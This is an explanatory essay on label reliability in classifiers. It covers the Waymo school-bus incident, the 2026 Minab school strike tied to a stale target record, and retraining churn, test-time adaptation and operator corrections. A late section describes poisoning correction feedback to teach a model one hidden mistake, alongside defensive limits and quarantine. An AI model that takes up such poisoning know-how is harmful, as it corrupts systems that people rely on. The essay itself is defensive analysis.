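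1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car.
4. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

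There was no crash, but Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus that shows these signals. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software to update it. The NTSB is still investigating and has not named a probable cause. Its account doesn't cover what the agent could see, why they answered "No", or how confident the car's software was.

The car stopped before it sent the question, so its software had already selected the safe action, and the answer reversed it. The question's wording may have made a mistake more likely because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off, and the software can't distinguish between the two. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as a possible answer, would remove the ambiguity. The car could then stay stopped unless it received a clear answer to both.

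The passing traffic was another source of outside information. Four drivers had gone past the bus by the time the agent replied, which might mislead a person or a program into thinking its signals were off. Drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a 2025 survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes in a year.

### Weighing the answer

To see how much a "No" should count, suppose the car's software gives a 95% probability that the signals are active, and the agent is right 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. Both percentages are invented.

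The odds that the signals are active start at 95 to 5, or 19. An agent answers "No" 2% of the time when the signals are active and 98% of the time when they are inactive. Bayesian updating, the method used earlier to combine sensor readings, therefore multiplies the odds by 0.02/0.98. The odds fall to about 0.39, a probability of 28%.

After a very reliable person answers "No", the chance that children are crossing under active signals is still more than one in four. If waiting needlessly does 1 unit of harm and passing a bus with active signals does 1,000, the expected harm is about 280 units from driving on and 0.7 from waiting. Waiting would remain the right choice even if passing were only three times as harmful as a needless wait.

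The answer depends heavily on where the software started:

| Probability of active signals before the answer | After one "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 28% |
| 99% | 67% |

A starting point of 95% may be too high if a car asks for help only when it is unsure. Starting from 50% would still leave 2%, which is about twenty times the threshold of 0.001 that these harms imply.

A single accuracy figure can also hide the error that matters. Suppose agents answer 1,000 questions about buses, of which only 50 have active signals. They miss 10 of those 50 and wrongly report active signals on 10 of the other 950. They are right 98% of the time but miss one active bus in five. At these error rates, a "No" lowers the 95% probability that the signals are active only to 79%.

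The calculation also assumes that the software's 95% is well calibrated and that the agent and the software make mistakes independently. If the software assigns 95% to every large yellow vehicle, the agent's answer should get more weight. If both are looking through the same dirty lens, the agent's "No" is weaker evidence than it seems.

Outsiders have little data to check any of this. School Bus Fleet reports that US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and other driverless vehicle companies how often their remote operators intervene, and that every company refused to disclose it. Markey also found that a substantial share of Waymo's operators hold no US driving licence. The missing licences are a reasonable concern, but the share of active school buses that operators miss would be a much better measure of their reliability on this question.

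A second opinion helps if it is independent. Another "No" from an equally reliable agent would reduce the 28% to about 0.8%, which is still eight times the threshold. A third "No" would reduce it to about 0.02%, but the bus would probably leave before that answer came.

The system should also keep using what the car's own cameras detect after a person answers. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off. Each new view of them counts against the answer if the system treats it as one piece of evidence, but can't change the decision if the system treats the answer as an order.

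### The school in Minab

In Minab, in southern Iran, a building kept its old label after it had changed, whereas in Austin a new answer led a car to abandon a correct decision. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during morning lessons. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a US military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and had made a targeting mistake.

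The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes how it became separate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on what happened to the US records. Together they give this history:

| Date | The building | The US target record |
|---|---|---|
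| 2013 | Part of the base | Military, which was correct |
| 2013 to 2016 | A fence goes up, the watchtowers come down and three public entrances open | Military |
| 2019 | A school | Military. An analyst notes the changes in a tool that has no link to the target database |
| 2019 to 2026 | A school with its own online presence | Military. Staff review the building several times, but nobody updates the database |
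| 28 February 2026 | A school with pupils inside | Military. Officers at US Central Command use the label to prepare the strike |

Bloomberg published the story of the analyst's note on 27 June, according to Зеркало.az's *Bloomberg* (2026). It listed the missed note and the unconnected intelligence systems among the errors investigators had identified.

The correction therefore existed for about seven years without reaching the people who needed it. Old images only partly explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the fence had been standing for at least three years. Newer images would have helped, but someone could have noticed the change by comparing even the seven-year-old images with those from 2013.

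The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a July CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify outdated intelligence. The sources said that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

That account is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that reviewers with outdated information and no comparison of old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the label. Both accounts could be true if the people who dismissed the warnings were not the ones who later reviewed the target, which only the investigation's records can show.

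The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In May, the head of Central Command had said that the investigation was "coming to an end" (*Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described pressure from Congress. Most public information about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials and satellite images.

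Death counts also differ. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. The research group Airwars identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

### What part AI played

People chose the target. Officers prepared the coordinates, and under US doctrine a commander decides whether to strike. The dispute is over how strongly software influenced their choice.

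The software is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That doesn't show that the school was one of them, and Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered functions.

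In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, for the strike. But by September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to it, along with old intelligence and satellite images. According to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Bloomberg report also linked Maven to the strike.

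The building's military label came from a database, where people had entered it when it was true. None of these versions describes a classifier that examined the building and labelled it military. It is still unclear whether Maven passed the label on in a form that made it look freshly checked, and whether its speed left people less time to doubt it. Just Security raises the first possibility, saying the software may have "laundered" an existing error into the strike plan with "a false aura of analytical confidence".

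Larry Lewis, the analyst who studied US misidentification in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

The US military has since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. But it can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst acts on a flag and nobody fixes the original record, the same wrong label can reappear in the next strike plan.

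### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces someone to look again. How soon it should fall depends on how quickly things change and how much harm a stale label can do. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 2% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year. The chance that a record has become wrong then grows with its age:

| Time since the last observation | Chance that the building is now civilian |
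|---|---|
| 18 days | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 2% |
| 5 years | 10% |
| 10 years | 18% |

If a strike is acceptable only when the chance of hitting a civilian building is below 0.1%, planners have to recheck the target about every 18 days, even though buildings rarely change. Almost one in five ten-year-old records would be wrong. The Decoder reports that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and that the main target database, which dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual entry. Just Security compares Minab with the US bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which reportedly involved an outdated map.

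If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon's platform already had something like expiry dates, but users could dismiss the warnings. An expiry date protects people only if the system enforces it. Once the date passes, the system should change the label to "unverified" and block strikes on the target until there is a new observation.

A new observation is essential because people can renew a date without checking anything. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times and left its label unchanged. A system can guard against this by accepting a renewal only with an image or report newer than the last one.

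The main objection to re-checking targets is the workload. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. If re-checking each one took two hours, 1,000 targets would need 2,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 50 analysts. Such expertise is scarce, and The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. But the effort looks modest beside that of the campaign, and the building had stood in the same place for years. The objection is stronger for a moving vehicle, because its position may be out of date in minutes and it may be gone before anyone has checked it.

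Expiry should work differently for records that protect an object and records that make it a target. If a record that lists a building as a hospital expires, the building should stay protected until someone has checked whether it is still a hospital. Otherwise a missed review could make a hospital a target.

### More evidence to remove protection than to grant it

Similarly, when new information arrives, a system can use a form of hysteresis, requiring little evidence for a change of class that protects people and much more for one that exposes them to danger.

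Suppose that notes like the analyst's 2019 note are right only 60% of the time. If every label change requires 95% certainty, the note has no effect. An asymmetric rule would suspend the building from the target list at once, pending a check. If the note is wrong, the military loses some time. In Austin, the same rule would have held the car immediately after a "Yes" but required a second source to support a "No".

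Just Security explains that under the laws of war, when there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object, such as a school or home, has a military use, the attacker must presume that it doesn't. This rule comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined. In Minab, the record listed the building as part of a naval base, so people reading it had no reason to doubt its military use. Because a stale label can keep the presumption from being applied, the check has to start with the building itself rather than its label.

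An opponent who learns about an asymmetric rule can exploit it, for example by painting a hospital symbol on an ammunition store. The rule limits the damage if weak evidence leads only to a suspension and a check, not lasting protection. But an opponent could still paint enough symbols to keep the analysts busy for weeks, and there is no complete solution to that.

False alarms from honest sources are also a problem. If most suspensions prove unnecessary, users will start to dismiss them, as officials reportedly did with the warnings before Minab. Whoever runs the system should therefore track how many suspensions were justified and improve the sources that raise too many false alarms.

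### When protection really changes

A permanent protected label for schools and hospitals would not match the law, because protection depends partly on what people are doing. Additional Protocol I defines a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school can become a lawful target if soldiers fire from it, and can regain its protection after they leave. Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender.

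Fixed labels would also preserve mistakes. A system that had frozen its labels in 2013 would have listed the Minab building as military forever.

A better design stores what an object is separately from how people are using it. "School building" might stay accurate for decades, while "soldiers firing from the roof" might be out of date within an hour. Each fact needs its own source and expiry date, and the system should work out the object's status from these facts when someone is about to act. Similarly, storing a pedestrian's motion separately from the class keeps a change in one from erasing the other.

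Some legal rules require a delay. A hospital that one side uses to harm its enemy generally loses its protection only after a warning, with reasonable time to comply where appropriate, has gone unheeded. Software that removed the "hospital" label as soon as it detected gunfire would skip that step. Even when a target is lawful, the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage before striking.

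Lawyers disagree about how far an honest mistake excuses an attacker. Just Security notes that the US view accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful. Just Security considers a war crimes prosecution over Minab unlikely because it would require intent, but treats the failure to check as a separate violation. Human Rights Watch likewise rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake". The Asser Institute goes further, arguing that the failure was so obvious that the planners could hardly deny having accepted the risk.

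The disagreement is largely about what information the planners had. A system should therefore log which warnings it displayed, who dismissed them and the reason they gave. CNN's sources described warnings that the intelligence was old. That is weaker than a warning that the building was a school, and a good log would distinguish the two.

### A second check from a different source

Additional checks add little if they rely on the same information as the first. US doctrine places a military lawyer in the targeting process at each level, but as Just Security points out, a legal review based on the same stale record would not have revealed the error.

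The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public map services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are wrong, and the comparison flags 90% of the wrong records and 5% of the correct ones. An analyst would then examine 67 records instead of 1,000, of which 18 would be wrong and 49 correct. Two wrong records would still get through, so expiry dates are worth keeping as well, since they rely on different evidence.

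Public maps contain errors, and an opponent can add false entries. Image-recognition software also makes mistakes. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Current versions may do much better. Mistakes by a check that can clear a target for attack can kill people, but even a weak check is useful if it can only suspend a target, because its mistakes then take up analysts' time.

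The check also has to be compulsory. Under US doctrine, target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it before the Minab strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

### When the person and the machine disagree

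When a person and the system disagree about an object's class, neither answer should always override the other. The Austin car would drive past the bus if it always accepted the person's answer, and if it always kept its own classification, nobody could correct it for mistaking a painted advertisement for a stop sign. A disagreement is a sign that something is wrong, so the system should keep to the safer action and ask someone else.

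The second person should see fresh images but not the first answer, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already been shown. If the two disagree, the car can keep waiting until the stop arms fold away. The log should record the disagreement and, once it is known, the correct answer. Otherwise, a wrong "No" could later become a training example for the model.

Waiting can also be dangerous. School Bus Fleet reports that during a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. Waiting is a good rule at a school bus, but in an intersection the safer action may be to clear the road slowly. Designers have to choose the safer action for each situation in advance, and give emergency crews a quick way to move the car.

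For a weapon, the safer action is usually to hold fire, but a crew that believes it is under attack will disagree. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. When a crew has only seconds to decide, nobody else can review the case, so the display has to make such a conflict obvious to the people already looking at it.

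Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. For driverless cars, that check is fairly easy. The school bus in Austin carried cameras that recorded the whole event, and a company could compare a sample of its agents' answers with such footage every month. If agents missed 2% of buses with active signals, a check of 1,000 such buses would usually give an estimate between 1% and 3%. The company could then replace the invented 98% in the calculation with a figure for its own agents.

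## Updating the model

Engineers use new recordings and operators' answers to train the next version of a model. A good update corrects more labels than it makes wrong, but it also changes the labels of objects whose appearance hasn't changed. A system can therefore become more accurate on average and still produce labels that the people and software relying on it aren't prepared for.

### Why retraining changes labels

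Training a neural network involves chance. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) lists the sources of randomness: the grouping of training examples, the starting weights, the preparation of the data, and the hardware. Two training runs on the same data therefore produce slightly different boundaries between classes, and the resulting models can classify objects near a boundary differently.

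Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of the same network that differed only in their starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4%. Because they were equally accurate, replacing one with the other would correct as many labels as it made wrong, up to 5.2% of the photographs each way. Even switching from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 changed about 3% of the labels from right to wrong.

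Labels with a narrow margin are the most likely to change when the model is updated. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two models are less likely to disagree on an input when they are more confident in their labels. An update could easily flip the label of an object whose scores for pedestrian and cyclist are nearly equal, as a shadow did in the earlier example.

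Some changes have the same effect without any retraining. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tests detectors that take their class names as text. When the query changed to "person hat", GLIP lost 31% of the correct detections it had made with the original query. Training GLIP on the task reduced the loss to 2%, and OWLv2 lost none with any of the queries. Replacing a single component can also do damage, as *RAGFlip* (2026) describes for the document retriever in a search system. Engineers should therefore compare labels before and after any change to the software that produces them.

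### Churn and negative flips

Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate* (2016), defined churn as the share of cases on which two versions of a model give different labels. Churn includes corrections, so Yan and colleagues later used the negative flip rate, which counts only the labels that an update spoils:

churn = cases with a different label ÷ all cases

negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong ÷ all cases

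The positive flip rate is the share of examples that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate.

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 92% to 94% on 1,000 test cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 900 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 40 | 40 |

The update corrects 40 of the 1,000 labels and makes 20 correct ones wrong, so the negative flip rate is 2%. Both versions mislabel another 40 objects, and the new version may give any of these a different wrong label. The update therefore changes between 60 and 100 labels, a churn of 6% to 10%, although accuracy rises by only two points.

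The same gain in accuracy can come with very different amounts of churn. In Cormier and colleagues' example, a classifier improves from 90% to 91%. At best, it corrects 1% of cases and changes nothing else. At worst, it corrects 10% and introduces errors in another 9%, so 19% of the labels change.

To compare models with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate that would result if the two versions made their mistakes independently. In the 1,000-case example, the independent rate would be 0.92 × 0.06, or about 5.5%. The update's actual negative flip rate of 2% is about 36% of that, so the two versions tend to get the same cases right.

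### Finding the flips

An engineer can count churn without correct labels by running both versions on a large set of recordings. People then need to review only the cases on which the versions disagree. In the example, reviewers would check 60 to 100 cases instead of 1,000 and still find every negative flip. They would miss the cases in which both versions make the same mistake.

Lower churn also makes it easier to show that an update helps. To establish that the new classifier is better, reviewers need to check about 10 disagreements in Cormier and colleagues' best case and almost 1,000 in their worst, because there corrections only slightly outnumber new mistakes. The test recordings should be fresh, since a team that tries many candidate models on the same set will eventually find one that looks better by luck.

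For an object detector, the tester first has to match each real object to its detections from both versions. If the old version detected a person and the new one misses them, that also counts as a negative flip, even though there is no new label to compare. As with other label changes, the number of flips is a poor measure of the harm, so replaying them through the planner is worthwhile.

### Keeping the old version's correct answers

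The simplest remedy is to give extra weight in training to the cases that the old version got right. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tried this on predictions of reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. With the simpler of their two kinds of classifier, they could usually preserve more of the old correct answers at first with little loss of accuracy, but the loss grew as they tried to preserve more.

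Extra weight worked less well on images. Yan and colleagues got better results from distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's scores. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) proved that distilling from the old version is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. Such a limit also discourages corrections, so Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, puts more weight on matching the old scores where the old version was right.

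They also tested ensembles, which average the outputs of several models so that the accidents of individual training runs partly cancel out. The table shows their results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for retraining the same network on the same data:

| Method | Negative flip rate | New version's error rate | Parameters in the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 6.44% | 30.29% | 12 million |
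| Extra weight on old correct answers | 5.72% | 29.34% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% | 12 million |
| Ensemble | 1.70% | 25.98% | 187 million |

On a second dataset, of plant and animal photographs, extra weight raised the rate from 7.77% to 11.07%, while focal distillation reduced it to 2.71%. The ensemble did best on both datasets, but it needs about 16 times as many parameters, so a vehicle's computer may not be able to run it in time. The old version was also an ensemble, so a team has to adopt ensembles before the update it wants to protect.

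These tests make the remedies look more effective than they are, because the new version had nothing new to learn. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied a harder case, in which the model was retrained to add classes. On ImageNet, ordinary retraining had a negative flip rate of 9.15% on the old classes. Distilling an ensemble into a single model reduced this to 7.61%, and Ricci and colleagues' method reduced it to about 6%.

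The method trains the new version with two teachers: the old version and an independently trained model that knows all the classes. It also raises the new classes' scores during training and removes this advantage afterwards, which leaves the old classes with wider margins. The variant with the fewest flips (6.02%) raised the overall error rate from 32.88% to 34.12%. Another variant had slightly more flips (6.09%) but an error rate of 32.76%. Both require training an extra model and leave about two-thirds of the flips in place.

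Other methods move the cost elsewhere:

- Codistillation trains several copies of a network together so that they learn from one another's predictions. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018), it reduced the differences between retrained versions by 35%, about as much as a two-model ensemble, without making the final model slower to run.
- *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) keeps both versions and chooses between their answers according to how confident each is. The system then has to run two models, and the choice depends on confidence scores that may be badly calibrated.
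- Weight interpolation blends the old and new versions' weights into one model. *RAGFlip* cites a 2024 study by Schumann and colleagues that proposes this to reduce negative flips while keeping the update's gains.

An option that needs fewer resources is to train several candidate models and choose among them. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon et al., 2024) studies models that perform almost equally well on the same task and uses their disagreements to estimate churn before an update. If five candidates are equally accurate, an engineer can choose the one whose flips do the least harm, then check it on recordings not used to choose it before releasing it.

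### Forgetting and replay

Forgetting is a loss of accuracy on earlier classes or conditions when a model trains on new data. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot's classifier only on recordings from its first snowy winter. The training adjusts weights that the classifier also uses in summer, but it doesn't penalise mistakes on dry pavements.

Average accuracy on the old conditions can hide many of the errors an update introduces. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) points out that forgetting is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate on the old data. Two updates can therefore show the same forgetting even if one makes one label in ten wrong and the other makes three in ten wrong, provided the second also corrects two more in ten than the first. By this measure, the update in the 1,000-case example would show no forgetting, despite its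 20 negative flips.

The usual remedy for catastrophic forgetting is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into the new data. Replay takes storage and training time, and there may be limits on how long a company can keep recordings of people in public. The choice of examples also matters. If 100 of a million stored scenes show a wheelchair user, a random 1% sample will contain about one of them. Keeping all 100 adds very little storage or training time and does much more to preserve the model's ability to recognize wheelchair users.

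Replay trains the model on old examples with correct labels, but it doesn't ensure that the new version classifies each object the same way as the old one. It therefore works best alongside distillation. Engineers can also freeze the early layers of the network, which extract visual features, and retrain only the final layer, which assigns the class. This limits forgetting, but it also limits how much the model can learn about snow.

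### Holding back an update

An operator can avoid negative flips entirely by keeping the old version, but in the 1,000-case example that leaves 80 errors instead of 60. The update corrects 40 errors and introduces 20 new ones, so keeping the old version does less harm only if the average new error is more than twice as harmful as the average corrected one. That could easily be true if the update corrects confusions between vans and lorries but misses a few pedestrians that the old version detected.

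An update that wasn't worth releasing in March may be worthwhile by September if the old version's accuracy falls as new kinds of vehicle appear. The team can also release an update for only some conditions. If the new version is better only at night, the system can use it then and keep the old version for the day. The team then has to maintain both versions, and the labels may change at dusk when the system switches between them.

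### Learning in the field

A scheduled update changes every robot's object labels at a known time. Engineers can compare the old and new models on the same recordings beforehand and restore the old one if something goes wrong. But between releases, the model can't adjust to new conditions.

A robot that learns while it works can adjust within minutes, but nobody has tested the exact model it will be running an hour later. If 200 robots learn separately, the operator soon has 200 different models, and a fault on one may be impossible to reproduce on another. Investigators would need regular copies of each robot's weights, because a version number no longer identifies the model.

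Learning in the field also takes computing time. In *CTTA-T* (2025), which concerns text, a model took 0.032 seconds per example without learning, 0.043 with the paper's method, and about 0.2 with the slowest alternative. With the delay added by the slowest method, a car travelling at 20 metres a second would move more than 3 metres further before its planner received each label.

### When a model trains on its own labels

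A robot in the field rarely receives correct labels to train on. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to new conditions without them, and many methods use the model's own predictions as labels instead. If an early prediction is wrong, the model trains on its own mistake.

Suppose a warehouse robot gives a hand-pushed trolley a score of 0.55 for "shelf" and 0.45 for "trolley". It then trains on "shelf" as the correct label, and each training step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between that score and 1. The score rises to 0.84 after 10 steps and 0.95 after 20, without any new evidence. The robot's labels also become steadier, which improves the flip rate even though the model is getting worse.

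Training only on confident labels helps, but it isn't enough. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have excluded the trolley at the start, but it would have accepted the decorative roadside board that the traffic-sign classifier mislabelled with 89% confidence.

Many methods try to break this loop with a second copy of the model. The copy, called the teacher, provides the labels, and the working model, called the student, learns from them. The teacher's weights then follow the student's slowly:

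new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows why this only delays the problem. After *n* updates, the original model makes up 0.999ⁿ of the teacher, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from past versions of the student, including whatever they learned from wrong labels. As the teacher gets worse, it gives the student worse labels, and updates from that student degrade the teacher further.

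This experiment used a teacher that never changes. The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and other distortions, after one pass and after 20 passes through the test sequence. "Consistency" trains the student to match the teacher's labels, while "contrastive" trains it to represent two altered views of the same photograph similarly.

| Training method | Teacher | One pass | 20 passes |
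|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Consistency | Follows the student | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Consistency | Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Contrastive | Follows the student | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4% | 36.9% |

All four methods look like clear improvements after one pass, but after 20 passes the consistency method with a moving teacher is less than half as accurate as the model that never adapted.

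Sójka and colleagues then ran four published methods on five long image sequences, with two batch sizes. The adapted model ended at least one percentage point below the original in 21 of the 40 runs, and in three when the teacher was fixed. The negative flip rate, measured against the original model, rose over time in most runs without a fixed teacher but stayed level when the teacher was fixed.

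A fixed teacher also limits what the student can learn. CoTTA, one of the four methods, reached 52.8% on the long ImageNet-C sequence in its original form with the larger batches, but only 35.4% with a fixed teacher. Even so, its negative flip rate was still rising. In another test, a version of CoTTA whose teacher changed ten times more slowly beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes but fell well below it over 100, so a test of only 20 passes would have favored the version that later failed.

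Accuracy does not collapse in every test. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three methods through 256 batches of distorted images, and none declined steadily. One of them, TENT, improved from 74.37% to 76.37% when the same kind of noise returned. But in Sójka and colleagues' much longer test on the same type of images, TENT averaged 20.1%, against 56.5% without adaptation. The difference in length probably explains much of the disagreement, so a robot that will run for months needs testing on far more than a few hundred batches.

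Another defence is to reset the model from time to time. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) describe how the failure ends with the model predicting only a few classes across all inputs. They argue that resets on a fixed schedule don't account for the actual risk of collapse, and that a full reset discards useful learning. They propose a method for deciding when to reset and which parts of the network to restore.

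The robot can also store a few hundred correctly labeled scenes and test the adapted model on them every hour. If the original model gets 480 of 500 right and the adapted one gets 30 of those 480 wrong, the negative flip rate is 30 of 500, or 6%, and the robot can return to the original. This test detects a loss of earlier knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model has improved in current conditions, such as fog.

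### Learning from operators' corrections

Human corrections avoid the feedback loop of a model training on its own labels, but they can introduce bias. Operators mostly see the cases that the system sends them, and these differ from ordinary traffic. If half the unclear shapes that a car refers to its operators are scooter riders, compared with 5% of similar shapes on the road, a model trained only on the referred cases will overestimate how common scooter riders are. When a scooter rider is twice as likely as other objects to produce a given image, the model will estimate a 67% probability that the image shows a scooter rider, although the correct figure on the road is about 10%.

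Cases that the system refers to an operator are not representative of everything it classifies, so training only on them biases the model. Adding a random sample of ordinary cases and weighting each group by how often it occurs in operation corrects this bias. The random sample also covers mistakes the system makes with confidence, which it doesn't refer to an operator. Engineers shouldn't count the absence of a correction as confirmation, because the operator may not have checked the classification.

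Even good corrections can make a system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked people to correct a simple game-playing agent's moves. After each round, the software switched to whichever of several ready-made agents best matched the corrections. Among participants who received every update automatically, the new agent did better in 74% of comparisons on the board they had corrected, but in only 65% across 18 boards. Testing an object classifier only on the cases that operators corrected would exaggerate the benefit in the same way, although the study concerned game moves rather than object classes.

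Some correct labels take weeks to arrive, and those for easy cases tend to come first. Suppose reviewers settle 80 of 100 cases on the first day and find 4 model errors, then take a month to settle the other 20 and find 10 more. The error rate is 5% for the first 80 cases but 14% for all 100. Retraining the model straight away also leaves out the cases from which it has most to learn.

A label added later must describe the object as it was when it was recorded, so each correction needs the original sensor data and the date of the recording.

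### Poisoned feedback

Anyone who can submit corrections can also submit false ones, either to make the model worse in general or to teach it one particular mistake. A particular mistake is harder to notice. If false corrections make the model misclassify only 5 more of 1,000 test cases, accuracy falls by half a percentage point, and improvements from the same update can easily hide that.

One defence against false corrections is to limit how many the system accepts from each operator. If 200 operators send 10,000 corrections and the system accepts at most 100 from each, one dishonest operator or stolen account can supply at most 1% of the total. But if only 120 of the corrections concern wheelchair users, the same account could supply 100 of those, so each operator also needs a limit within each class.

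Corrections that would remove protection from an object need an independent second review, just as they do while the system is running. The team can quarantine new corrections until it has compared a model trained with them to one trained without them. The test recordings need separate access controls, so that someone who corrupts the training data can't also corrupt the test. Storing the source of every correction lets the team remove one contributor's data and retrain the model. Retraining is necessary because deleting the data doesn't change a model already trained on it.

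An update can weaken a model's security even when nobody has tampered with it. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes manipulated inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new one misclassifies. Testing on ordinary images won't reveal these errors, so a comparison of two versions should include the manipulated inputs that the old version classified correctly.

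### When people rely on the old version's mistakes

People who work with a system learn where it tends to fail. An operator who knows that a drone confuses tractors with military vehicles will check every tractor and may trust the other labels. If an update fixes this error but makes the drone confuse fuel lorries with military vehicles, the operator will check the wrong vehicles.

Bansal and colleagues tested model updates in an online game. Workers judged 150 objects with the help of an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and could work out the right answer themselves for no reward. The adviser always failed on certain visible kinds of object, such as blue squares, so workers could learn when to ignore it. Halfway through, some groups received an adviser that was right 85% of the time.

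Teams did better with the more accurate adviser unless it made new kinds of mistake, in which case they did worse than teams that had kept the less accurate one.

For example, a worker who knows all the old adviser's weak spots accepts its 80 correct answers out of every 100 and earns $3.20. Suppose that all 15 of the new adviser's mistakes fall on objects for which the worker used to trust the old adviser. A worker who keeps the old habits still accepts 80 answers, but 15 of them are now wrong, so the worker earns only $0.20. After learning the new weak spots, the worker could earn $3.40. In this extreme case, the loss comes entirely from the time it takes to relearn.

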